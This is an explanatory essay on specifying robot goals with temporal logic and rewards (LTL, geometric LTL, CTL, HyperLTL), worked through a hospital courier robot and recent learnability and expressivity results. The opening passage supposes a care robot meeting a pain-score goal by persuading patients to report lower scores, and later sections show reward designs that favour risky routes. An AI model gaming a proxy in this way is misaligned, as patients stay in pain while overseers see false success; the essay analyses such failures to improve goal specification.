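The robot's model might include the patient's heart rate and the pain score on the chart. The formula `F low_pain_score` is easy to write, but a robot could satisfy it by persuading patients to report lower scores. As Wentworth argues, people want the thing itself, not just the belief that they have it.

A few labelled examples would help much less here than in the factory, where a person can recognize welding in a picture. When nurses label patients as free of pain, they record what they believe, and they are sometimes mistaken. A network trained on these labels may learn to predict when a patient will seem comfortable to a nurse. Patients who seem comfortable are usually free of pain, but a robot that is good at making patients seem comfortable could do so while they are still in pain.

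Wentworth's "if any" matters too. A doctor in 1750 might have asked for a medicine that restores the balance of the patient's humours, the four bodily fluids thought to determine health. Nothing in modern medicine corresponds to the humours, so matching old states with new ones won't translate this goal. Someone has to ask why the doctor wanted the balance. The obvious answer is the patient's health, but a formula about humours wouldn't have included it.

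## Scoring a formula in a single environment

Even if every predicate means what the hospital intends and every sensor works, a robot's success depends partly on chance, such as whether a visitor steps out of the lift. The usual score for a formula in such a setting is the probability that the robot satisfies it. Calculating that probability requires a model of the building that includes these chance events.

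A Markov decision process (MDP) is such a model. It has states, actions and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. But whether a delivery counts under `¬close U delivered` depends on whether the robot came too close to anyone on the way. An engineer therefore turns the formula into an automaton that tracks the relevant part of the past.

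### From the formula to an automaton

To build the automaton, the engineer works out what the robot still has to do after each instant. At the start, it has to satisfy the whole formula. If `delivered` is true now, nothing remains. If `close` is true and `delivered` is not, no continuation can satisfy the formula. If neither is true, the robot must still satisfy the same formula from the next instant. The automaton needs one state for each of these three outcomes.

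| Current state | If `delivered` is true | If only `close` is true | If neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | done | failed | waiting |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

The robot satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches "done". In the visitor run, the automaton stays in "waiting" at instants 0 and 1 and moves to "failed" at instant 2, so the delivery at instant 3 does not change the result. If `close` and `delivered` become true at the same instant, the automaton moves to "done", because U requires the robot to keep its distance only before the delivery.

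The stricter goal `F delivered ∧ G ¬close` also needs three states, but its middle state means "delivered, and no one too close so far", so a robot in that state can still fail.

### The automaton and the building together

Suppose the robot is in the pharmacy with a packet and can choose between two routes to the ward:

- Through the lift lobby, it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the ward without coming too close to anyone. Otherwise somebody steps out of the lift beside it, and it then carries on to the ward.
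- Through the service corridor, it has a 75 per cent chance of reaching the ward without coming too close to anyone, and a 5 per cent chance of coming too close. In the other 20 per cent of cases a door stays shut, and the robot returns to the pharmacy.

The combined model, called the product, has a state for every pair of a place and an automaton state. When the robot moves, the transition probabilities determine its new place, and the predicates that hold there determine the new automaton state. A robot that met somebody in the lobby arrives in the state (ward, failed), and a robot that met nobody arrives in (ward, done). The original MDP has only one state for both. In the product, the robot can choose its best action from the current state alone, because that state includes the relevant history.

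Let v be the highest achievable probability of success from (pharmacy, waiting). Reaching "done" is worth 1 and reaching "failed" is worth 0, so

`v = max(0.9, 0.75 + 0.2v)`

If the robot always takes the service corridor, v = 0.75 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.9375. This is higher than the lobby's 0.9, so the best strategy is to keep trying the corridor. One attempt is less likely to succeed than a trip through the lobby, but a shut door only delays the robot, and the formula has no deadline. For a large building, a computer can start with v = 0 and apply the equation repeatedly, which here gives 0.9, 0.93, 0.936, 0.9372 and so on.

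Some goals for infinite runs have no moment of final success. Under `F delivered ∧ G ¬close`, a robot that runs forever has to make the delivery and stay clear of people forever. The calculation for such goals uses end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the robot can stay forever and get from any state to any other. A robot that has delivered the packet and parked in a locked room is in one. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains that the highest probability of satisfying a formula is the highest probability of ending up in an end component where every run satisfies it, so the problem is again one of reaching certain states.

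*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the states from which the robot can succeed with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible. The transitions' exact probabilities affect only the chance of reaching those states.

### When no penalty is large enough

The satisfaction probability ranks strategies differently from a sum of rewards, and there may be no choice of rewards that removes the difference. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small example, which can be adapted to the courier. The robot can squeeze past a visitor, which makes `close` true for one step, and reach the ward on the next. Or it can use a side passage, which takes equally long, but there its wheels slip with probability p and it stays stuck beside an occupied bed,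 too close to the patient, forever.

Under `¬close U delivered`, squeezing past has no chance of success and the side passage has a chance of 1 − p. The side passage is therefore better unless the robot is certain to slip.

Now suppose that the robot gets a reward of 1 for the delivery and a penalty of r for every step spent too close to somebody, with a discount factor γ of 0.8 per step. Counting from the first step after the choice, the two options are worth:

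- squeezing past: −r + γ
- side passage: (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ)

The last term comes from adding up a penalty of r at every step forever, which gives r/(1 − γ), or 5r here. The side passage is worth more when

`r · (1 − γ − p)/(1 − γ) > γp`

If p is less than 1 − γ, both sides can be divided by the fraction on the left, and the condition becomes

`r > γp(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p)`

| Chance of slipping, p | Penalty needed with γ = 0.8 |
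|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 0.053 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.16 |
| 0.15 | more than 0.48 |
| 0.19 | more than 3.04 |
| 0.2 or higher | no penalty works |

This happens because the expected reward depends on how much closeness the robot can expect, while the formula depends on whether there is any. Squeezing past brings one penalty for certain. The side passage brings five penalties, after discounting, with probability p. Once p reaches 0.2, the side passage has at least as much expected closeness as squeezing past, so a larger penalty doesn't make the robot choose it. At p = 0.3, the robot chooses the side passage only if the penalty is negative, below −0.48, which rewards it for being too close to people. Littman and colleagues note that this is bound to cause other problems.

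A robot that discounts the future less does worse. With γ = 0.99, being stuck forever is equivalent to 100 penalties, and the method fails when the chance of slipping reaches just 1 per cent.

One repair is to apply the penalty only once, however long the agent stays close. The side passage then has the higher value when r > γp/(1 − p). For every p below 1, some penalty is now large enough, but the size needed still depends on p. It is about 0.34 for p = 0.3 and more than 7.2 for p = 0.9. A better repair is to use the automaton and give a reward of 1 for entering "done" and nothing for anything else. Squeezing past then has a value of 0, and the side passage has a positive value whenever p is below 1, so there is no penalty to choose.

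### Almost always is not always

Littman and colleagues want a specification to work like a computer program that takes the environment as input and outputs the agent's strategy. The goal should be environment-independent, meaning that a single specification describes the intended behaviour in every environment to which it is applied. LTL seems well suited to this, but it causes problems when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities from experience.

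Their example uses the formula `G good` on infinite runs. The agent starts in a good state and chooses one of two actions, which it then repeats. Each action has its own fixed probability of keeping the agent in the good state at every step. If that probability is exactly 1, the formula is certain to hold. If it is 0.99, the chance that the agent is still in the good state falls to 37 per cent after 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Over an infinite run the chance is 0, and it is also 0 if the probability per step is 0.999999.

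A robot that has seen 1,000 good steps in a row can't tell whether the probability of a good step is exactly 1 or slightly less, because a probability of 0.9999 would produce the same record about nine times out of ten. More data would rule out 0.9999, but not every value below 1. This matters much less with discounted rewards, because a nearly correct model of the environment leads to nearly optimal behaviour.

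Littman and colleagues therefore propose geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has probability 1 − μ of expiring at each step. If "always" expires before a violation, it counts as satisfied. If "eventually" or "until" expires before the goal is reached, it counts as failed.

Suppose μ is 0.9, so that an operator lasts ten steps on average, and let p now be the probability of staying in the good state. At a good state, "always" expires successfully with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise it continues, and the agent is in the same position again if the next state is good. The probability of satisfaction v is therefore given by

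`v = (1 − μ) + μpv`, so `v = (1 − μ)/(1 − μp)`

For p = 1 this is 1, and for p = 0.99 it is 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. The sudden drop from 1 to 0 has gone. The slope is steepest at p = 1, where it equals μ/(1 − μ), or 9, so an error of 0.001 in the estimate of p changes v by at most 0.009. (The paper prints a different formula, and at one point its text names the route through the bad state as the preferred one. Both appear to be slips, since its own transition rule gives the results here.)

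Geometric LTL can also express tasks with several stages. In one demonstration, an agent on a grid of 25 cells has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. Combining the grid with the formula increases the number of states from 25 to 98. The agent goes around a blue barrier to reach red, then straight through the barrier to reach green. A reward based only on colour could hardly produce this behaviour, because blue is forbidden only until the agent reaches red.

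### Does expiry make a goal independent of the environment?

In the slip example, geometric LTL gives the intended choice for every slip probability below 1, because squeezing past always scores 0. But the two routes in that example are equally long. Suppose instead that the courier can choose between a safe 20-step route and a 2-step route with a 50 per cent risk of a crash, and that the operator has to survive every step.

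| Route | No expiry | 10% expiry per step | 1% expiry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 20 steps | 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Risky, 2 steps | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

With a 10 per cent chance of expiry at each step, the robot takes the route on which it crashes half the time. Cutting the chance to 1 per cent solves the problem in this building, but not in one where the safe route takes 200 steps, because the chance of completing them all before expiry is only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The hospital now has to match μ to the length of the corridors instead of matching a penalty to the slip probability.

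Littman and colleagues mention that their agents tend to prefer satisfying formulas quickly. This is often desirable, and it resembles the discounting operators of *Discounting in LTL*. But a preference for speed that can outweigh a 50 per cent crash risk substantially changes the goal. The claim of environment independence therefore seems too strong, although the method does remove the failure that motivated it.

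### What finite experience can teach

The trouble with `G good` affects nearly all of LTL. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask which formulas are "probably approximately correct" learnable. A formula qualifies if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal strategy with high probability in every environment. The number of steps the algorithm needs must grow only moderately with the size of the environment and the required accuracy and confidence, and must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

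They prove that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number H such that the first H instants always determine whether the formula is true. For example, `good ∧ X good` is finitary with H = 2, but `F delivered` and `G ¬close` are not finitary.

The proof starts from two environments that look alike. Suppose the courier stands in front of two unmarked buttons. One opens a door to the ward and the other opens a trapdoor into a cellar with no way out, but each works only with probability p per press. If neither has worked during N practice presses, the robot can only guess which is which. The probability of seeing nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in at least one of the two possible arrangements the guess is wrong at least half the time. To keep the probability of failure below δ, the robot therefore needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

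`N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)`

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 0.01, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no fixed number of presses is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, they find a loop that settles the formula one way if the agent repeats it forever, but the agent could still leave the loop after any finite number of repetitions and reverse the verdict.

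They also tested several published learning algorithms on an environment like the one with the buttons, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The algorithms learned, but the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves the impossibility for simple reachability and safety goals such as `F delivered` and `G ¬close`.

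Yang and colleagues describe four ways around the theorem:

- **Use a finitary goal.** If the courier's shift always ends after eight hours and the robot logs its state every two seconds, 14,400 instants settle any formula about the shift. The hospital pays for this with a goal that ignores everything afterwards, and possibly with a very long training period.
- **Accept a best-effort guarantee.** The algorithm returns a strategy together with a bound on how far it may be from the best. In the worst case the bound is 1, which says nothing.
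- **Find out more about the environment.** If the engineers know that a working button responds at least once in 100 presses on average, 230 presses of one button give a 90 per cent chance of seeing what it does.
- **Change the goal to something similar.** Geometric LTL does this, though Yang and colleagues left open whether it is learnable in their sense.

The theorem concerns guarantees for every possible environment, so it doesn't show that a robot will fail to learn `F delivered` in an ordinary hospital, where important doors that open only once in a million tries are rare. But nobody can certify the result from a finite training record alone.

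### Errors in turning automata into rewards

Most researchers still use rewards to train agents on LTL goals, since many good algorithms exist for maximizing them. Alur and colleagues describe the usual method: translate the formula into an automaton, form its product with the MDP, attach rewards to the product's transitions, and run a standard learning algorithm. Attaching the rewards proved harder than expected.

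The earliest attempt, by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, used Rabin automata, which have pairs of "bad" and "good" transitions. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it makes the good transitions infinitely often and the bad ones only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues rewarded good transitions and heavily penalized bad ones. In 2018 Hahn and colleagues showed that the resulting strategies may not be optimal, even when some strategy satisfies the formula with certainty.

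The reward depends on how often good transitions occur, whereas the formula requires only that they never stop occurring. A strategy that always makes a good transition every ten steps earns 0.1 per step. With equal probability, a second strategy either makes a good transition at every step or never makes one, so it earns 0.5 per step on average. The reward therefore favours the second strategy, even though that strategy satisfies the formula only half the time.

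*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) adapts this counterexample to a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. An electrical wire hangs across the passage between rooms A and B. The robot can go the long way round, or it can try to fix the wire, with a one in five chance of being disabled. If all four sides of the building are equally long, the robot walks six sides per round on the safe route and four after a repair. The safe strategy therefore completes 1/6 of a round per side walked, and the risky one completes 0.8 × 1/4 = 1/5 on average. Rewarding each completed round thus encourages the robot to take the risk, although it is certain to patrol forever only if it follows the safe strategy.

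The 2018 paper avoids the problem with a different type of automaton, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has good transitions but no bad ones. At every good transition, the run ends in success with a small probability. A run with infinitely many good transitions is therefore certain to end in success, however rarely they occur. As that small probability approaches 0, the score approaches the true satisfaction probability. Some value is small enough to give an optimal strategy, but Yang and colleagues note that it depends on transition probabilities the agent doesn't know. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) adds that engineers can now convert Rabin automata into suitable Büchi automata.

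Discounting is a further obstacle. Alur and colleagues prove that for a goal as simple as `F delivered`, no single discounted reward gives an optimal strategy for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the full history. Suppose the courier can wait at a door that opens with probability 0.001 at each step, or take a gamble that delivers the packet at once half the time and otherwise wrecks the robot. Waiting is certain to succeed eventually, but with a reward of 1 on delivery and a discount of 0.99, it has a value of about 0.09, compared with about 0.5 for gambling. A discount closer to 1 would correct this case, but a door that opens less often would bring the problem back. Geometric LTL has the same difficulty with long routes, because random expiry has the same effect as a discount.

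### Average rewards and learning in the limit

Averaging the reward over an infinite run removes the preference for early success, but it also gives no weight to single events. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, consider a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that never visits has the same long-run average as one that visits once, because one visit doesn't change an infinite average. If the reward depends only on the current transition, no choice of reward values can give the two cars different averages.

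A reward machine, which is a reward function with a small internal memory, can do this. In the example, the memory counts the visits, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one and 0 otherwise. Le and colleagues prove that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, and that an agent can find the optimal strategy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1.

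Their reward machine has to use the environment's states and actions, though not its transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues had already shown that a reward machine based only on the predicates cannot work for goals like `G F at_pharmacy`. A robot may need an hour between pharmacy visits in one building and a minute in another. Rewards based on the predicates alone will sometimes favour frequent visits with a small risk of breakdown over rare visits that are certain to continue. So the hospital can use the same formula in two buildings, but it may need a different reward machine in each.

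Learning "in the limit" means that the strategies keep improving, with no guarantee of when they will be good enough. Palasamudram and colleagues strengthen this result for reachability goals, which include LTLf goals once an engineer has formed the product. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. The assumption may be false at first, but it is true from some stage onwards.

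Each strategy under consideration picks one fixed action for each state, so there are finitely many strategies and a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, any strategy whose value is within that error of the best is optimal. The stages' failure probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every strategy the algorithm produces is optimal.

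But the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues calculate a lower limit for the gap. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, it is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which the permitted error would reach only at stage 193. In practice the strategies settled much sooner, at stage 2 in the median case across nine standard benchmarks with ten trials each. In a benchmark about processes that compete for shared resources, the agent had a good strategy long before it had evidence that the strategy was good, because the upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

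Other recent work makes different compromises. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) gives a weaker guarantee, which still allows infinitely many suboptimal strategies during learning. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) argues that existing methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because they need too much data and it is unclear how to set their most important parameters. Shao's method reuses each observed step of the environment for several states of the automaton, since the building behaves the same way whether or not the robot has already failed.

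Researchers are also training agents to follow formulas they have not seen before, as in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026). *SpecRLBench* (2026) tests this kind of generalization. A courier trained this way might follow a new delivery rule on the day the hospital writes it, though without the guarantees discussed above.

### What a capable agent must have learned

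An agent that can follow many different formulas in one environment presumably knows a lot about that environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. In their theorem, an agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal in a certain set, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any strategy could achieve. With δ = 0.1, a courier needs a success probability of at least 0.81 where the best possible is 0.9, but only 0.18 where the best possible is 0.2.

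Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state eventually" or "reach that state next", or a choice between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most δ, with δ below 1, for all such goals up to depth n. According to the theorem, anyone who can query the agent's strategy can then estimate each transition probability P of the environment with an error of at most

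`√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))`

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For instance, the goals could be "the lift door opens at most k times in the next 50 tries" and "the door opens more than k times in the next 50 tries". If the door opens with probability 0.8, an ideal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 39 and "at most k" from 40 onwards. We can infer the probability from the switching point, even though the agent never stated it. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but the theorem limits how far its switching point can be from the ideal one.

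With δ = 0.1, the bound gives the following errors:

| True probability | Goals up to depth 51 | Goals up to depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.002 |

An agent that can handle very deep goals must have an accurate model, even if it fails often. With δ = 0.9 and depth 5,001, the error for a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.032. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. At depth 51, the error for an event with a probability of 1 per cent can be twice the probability itself, so a courier could be quite competent by this measure and still be badly wrong about how often a visitor steps out of the lift.

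Depth also matters because, as Richens and colleagues prove, we can infer nothing useful about the transition probabilities from the strategy of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach a state in one step, but not how likely it is to do so. In experiments, the error of the recovered model fell as agents learned to handle deeper goals, even when they violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates on some goals.

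"Contain" here means only that the agent's choices, taken together, carry enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores them in a separate part of its program or consults them when it plans.

The environment must also be finite, with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must observe the environment's state completely and be able to get from every state to every other. A hospital breaks most of these conditions to some degree. Visiting hours change the probabilities, and the robot can't see round corners. The last condition excludes the robot stuck forever beside the bed, the cellar with no way out and the patrol robot put out of service by the wire. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a capable courier has an accurate model of the dangers in buildings with such traps, even though a mistake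 there can't be undone.

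## What a formula about one history cannot say

When the courier's risk of slipping was high enough, no penalty could make the rewards rank the routes as the formula did. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) looks for such mismatches among 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying an objective. For each pair, it works out whether one can express everything the other can.

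### Four formalisms and four tasks

In this framework, an objective ranks all the stationary strategies that an agent could follow in an environment, with ties allowed. Each choice in a stationary strategy depends only on the current state, though it may be random. LTL ranks strategies by their probability of satisfying a formula. Markov rewards, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, depend only on the latest transition and rank strategies by the expected discounted sum of rewards. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

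Although people mostly want the best strategy, there are two reasons to compare whole rankings. First, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that in a given environment, Markov rewards can make any non-random stationary strategy optimal. An engineer can reward the robot for every step that matches the strategy. Second, learning algorithms rarely find the best strategy in a complex environment, so it matters how an objective ranks the imperfect ones.

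The table adapts four of the tasks to the courier.

| Task | Markov rewards | Reward machines | Average reward | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the cellar, with every risk of it equally bad | no | no | yes | yes |
| Take one lift up and the other down | no | yes | no | yes |
| Rank three places to wait | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prefer one of two routes to the same parking place | yes | yes | no | yes |

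In the cellar task, the robot waits in the pharmacy beside a one-way door. At each step it goes through the door with probability α and otherwise stays. As with `G good`, any α above 0 makes `G ¬cellar` certain to fail over an infinite run. Under LTL, staying therefore ranks first and all other strategies tie for last.

Markov rewards can't produce this ranking, because a tiny change in α changes a discounted sum only slightly. If all the strategies with α above 0 earned the same amount, the strategy with α = 0 would have to earn that amount too. For example, with a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the pharmacy and a discount of 0.9, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − α)), which is 10 for α = 0, 9.91 for α = 0.001, 9.17 for α = 0.01 and 1 for α = 1. Reward machines also discount, so they have the same limitation.

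This comparison doesn't clearly favor LTL. The same strategy is best under the rewards, which also rank a robot that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk above one that goes straight into the cellar. The result also depends on infinite runs, since the sudden drop disappears over a shift of fixed length.

The lift task shows a more serious weakness of Markov rewards. Suppose the robot rides up and down in turn, one ride per step, and the hospital wants it to use a different lift in each direction. The formula is `(lift_1 → X lift_2) ∧ (lift_2 → X lift_1)`. With Markov rewards, "up in 1, down in 2" must earn more than "up in 1, down in 1", so riding down must earn more in lift 2 than in lift 1. But "up in 2, down in 1" must also earn more than "up in 2, down in 2", so riding down must earn more in lift 1 than in lift 2. The same contradiction rules out average rewards. A reward machine can express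 this goal by storing the last lift used.

LTL fails at something much simpler. Suppose the robot can wait at its dock, in the corridor or in front of the fire exit, and the hospital prefers them in that order. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 express this. But if nothing is random, each strategy produces one trace, and a formula is either true or false of it, so LTL can sort the three strategies into at most two classes. (The graded logic LTL[F] doesn't have this problem.)

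Functions that assign a number to each whole history can express everything these four formalisms can, but they have limits too. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to succeed with probability at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far above that it gets. If success is worth u and failure v, a strategy that succeeds with probability p is worth pu + (1 − p)v. Strategies that succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 then tie only if u = v, but in that case a strategy with probability 0.1 ties with them too. Subramani and colleagues describe formalisms that can express such thresholds, but they suspect the most expressive ones are too hard to optimize in general.

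A designer can also combine a formula with rewards. In the ω-regular reward machines of Hahn and colleagues, the agent first maximizes the probability of satisfying a logical goal and only then the discounted reward. For example, a robot might have to bring mail and coffee to an office, earning a bonus for collecting the mail first so that the coffee doesn't get cold. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can't reproduce this kind of strict priority between two reward functions, except in trivial cases.

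### A new specification for every building

The comparison allows a different specification in each environment, whereas an environment-independent goal has to be the same everywhere. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

- Comparison of formalisms: for every environment, there is a specification that gives the right ranking.
- Environment-independent goal: there is a specification that gives the right ranking in every environment.

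Even if every case has a value that works, there may be no single value that works for all of them. For example, each slip probability below 1 had a once-only penalty for closeness that was large enough, but no single penalty was large enough for all those probabilities.

One of the proofs by Subramani and colleagues relies heavily on this freedom. They show that a suitable function of the discounted sum of rewards can express any function of the whole history. Suppose a building has ten possible transitions, numbered 0 to 9, and each gives a reward equal to its number. With a discount of 0.01, the history 3, 1, 4 followed by zeros is worth 3.0104, so the digits record the entire history. In a building with 200 transitions, the history 1, 0 and the history 0, 100, each followed by zeros, are both worth 1, so the engineer needs a smaller discount and a new function.

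LTL has the same freedom, because the predicates in the comparison are the environment's own transitions. A formula that keeps the robot out of the cellar refers to the moves that lead there. In another building those moves may not exist, or the same state numbers may describe the route to the ward. To reuse the formula, the hospital needs shared predicates such as `cellar` and a labelling function in each building that applies them correctly.

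The negative results do carry over to environment-independent goals. If no Markov reward function gives the right ranking in the building with two lifts, none can give it in every building. LTL's failure to rank three strategies carries over for the same reason. Shared predicates don't help, because within one building an engineer can replace each of them with a list of transitions, which the comparison already allowed.

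LTL can express a ranking in every building, but the formula may have to differ between buildings. The comparison therefore can't show whether logical goals transfer better than rewards.

### The robot can always get back

Suppose the hospital wants the robot to always be able to return to the pharmacy, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express modal tasks.

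LTL can't express this goal with a single formula for all buildings either. Take two buildings with a pharmacy and a ward, and the predicates `start` (the robot is in the pharmacy) and `at_ward`. In the open building, the door between the two rooms works from both sides. In the other building, it locks behind the robot. The robot goes to the ward and stays there, so the trace is the same in both:

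`start`, `at_ward`, `at_ward`, `at_ward`, …

Every LTL formula has the same truth value on identical traces. The robot's traces in the two buildings are identical, but it can return only in the open one, so no LTL formula over these predicates is true exactly when the robot can return.

Requiring the formula to hold in every possible run doesn't help. Every run that is possible in the building with the lock is also possible in the open one, where the robot may choose to stay on the ward. So a formula that holds in every run in the open building also holds in every run in the building with the lock.

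`G F start` is a different goal because it requires the robot to keep going back, so a robot that stays on the ward with the door open fails it. The hospital could add a predicate `locked` and require `G ¬locked`, but the next building may have a lift that needs a key card, which `locked` would not cover. A predicate `can_return` would work everywhere, but the labelling function would then have to compute from the map whether there is a way back, and the formula would only restate the result.

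In any one building, an engineer can list all the places with no way back and write a formula that forbids entering them. LTL can therefore express this goal in the sense of Subramani and colleagues, which allows a different formula for each building, even though no single formula expresses it for all buildings.

### Branching time

Branching-time logic can express the goal directly, because its formulas are about a tree of possible futures, like the trees that Rao and Georgeff used for agents. In computation tree logic, CTL, each temporal operator comes with a quantifier over paths: A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". The goal is

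`AG EF start`

The formula means that, whatever happens, at every moment some way of continuing leads back to the start. The same formula works in both buildings because A and E cover whatever moves each building allows.

`AG EF start` is easy to check in a small building. Suppose the pharmacy, the corridor and the ward connect in a row with two-way doors, and the corridor also leads to an archive whose door locks behind the robot. `EF start` is true in the pharmacy. It is also true in any place from which the robot can move to a place where it is true, so it is true in the corridor and therefore in the ward. The robot cannot leave the archive, so `EF start` is false there. Since the robot can reach the archive from the pharmacy, `AG EF start` is false at the pharmacy.

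That verdict applies to the building rather than to the robot's strategy, which may never take it near the archive. To judge the strategy, A should cover only what can happen when the robot follows it, while E should still cover everything the robot could do. In ordinary CTL, both quantifiers range over the same tree. E also includes outcomes that depend on luck, so `EF start` is true in the archive if a porter might happen to open the door. Logics of what agents can bring about treat this case separately.

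CTL cannot express some LTL formulas, such as `F G at_pharmacy`, which means "from some moment on, the robot never leaves the pharmacy". A larger logic, CTL*, includes both LTL and CTL.

### Goals that compare histories

The goal "Don't delay the nurses more than if the robot were absent" is even harder to express. Suppose a nurse's medicine round takes 45 minutes with the robot on duty. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the round would have taken without the robot, which the trace doesn't include. CTL can express that other futures exist, but it can't compare two of them moment by moment.

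A hyperproperty is a property of a set of traces, which allows such comparisons. HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced in 2014, puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula and marks each predicate with the trace it refers to. For the nurses, take all the possible runs of the ward, with and without the robot. Let `robot` hold throughout the runs with the robot, `call` whenever a patient calls, and `done` from the moment the nurse finishes the round. The goal could be:

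`∀τ ∀τ′. (G robot_τ ∧ G ¬robot_τ′ ∧ G (call_τ ↔ call_τ′)) → G (done_τ′ → done_τ)`

For every run τ with the robot and every run τ′ without it that has the same patient calls, the nurse must finish no later in τ than in τ′.

The formula is probably too strict. Suppose that, with the same calls, a round without the robot takes 30, 35 or 50 minutes, depending on how busy the lifts are. A round of 45 minutes with the robot then fails, because the nurse might have been lucky and finished in 30. A weaker formula asks only for some comparable run that is no faster:

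`∀τ ∃τ′. G robot_τ → (G ¬robot_τ′ ∧ G (call_τ ↔ call_τ′) ∧ G (done_τ′ → done_τ))`

A time of 45 minutes now passes because of the 50-minute run, even on a day when the lifts are quiet and the nurse would have needed only 30. The hospital presumably wants something in between.

### Learning strategies for hyperproperties

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on HyperLTL goals. In its main example, a firefighting robot has to put out three fires and a medical robot has to reach two victims. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medical robot must not enter a burning cell until the firefighting robot has put out the fire there. The formula begins with ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, which means that for every path of the firefighting robot, there is a path of the medical robot that meets all the requirements.

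The method replaces "there is" with a Skolem function, which returns the right path. For example, for every whole number there is a larger one, and the function "add one" gives such a number. Here the function takes the firefighter's path and returns a path for the medical robot, so learning it means learning how to respond to a teammate. A standard learning algorithm learns the function, using rewards based on the formula's robustness.

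On a grid of nine cells, the trained robots needed about 144 steps to reach the victims, compared with 787 for robots using the best of several hand-written reward functions. On 25 cells, the trained robots needed about 8,058 steps, while those with hand-written rewards did not finish within 10,000.

In another test, two robots had to reach their goals on a map without colliding. The table gives the average number of steps and collisions for ordinary learning, learning with a shield that blocks unsafe actions, and HypRL.

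| Map | Ordinary learning | With a shield | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.2 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

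The formula forbids collisions, but on two of the four maps the HypRL robots collided more often on average than robots with ordinary learning, although the results varied a lot between runs. One possible reason is that the algorithm maximizes expected robustness. Hsu and colleagues offer a proof that this also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, but that claim seems too strong. A strategy with a robustness of 10 in half its runs and −1 in the rest averages 4.5, so it beats a strategy that always scores 1, even though it violates the formula half the time and the other strategy never does.

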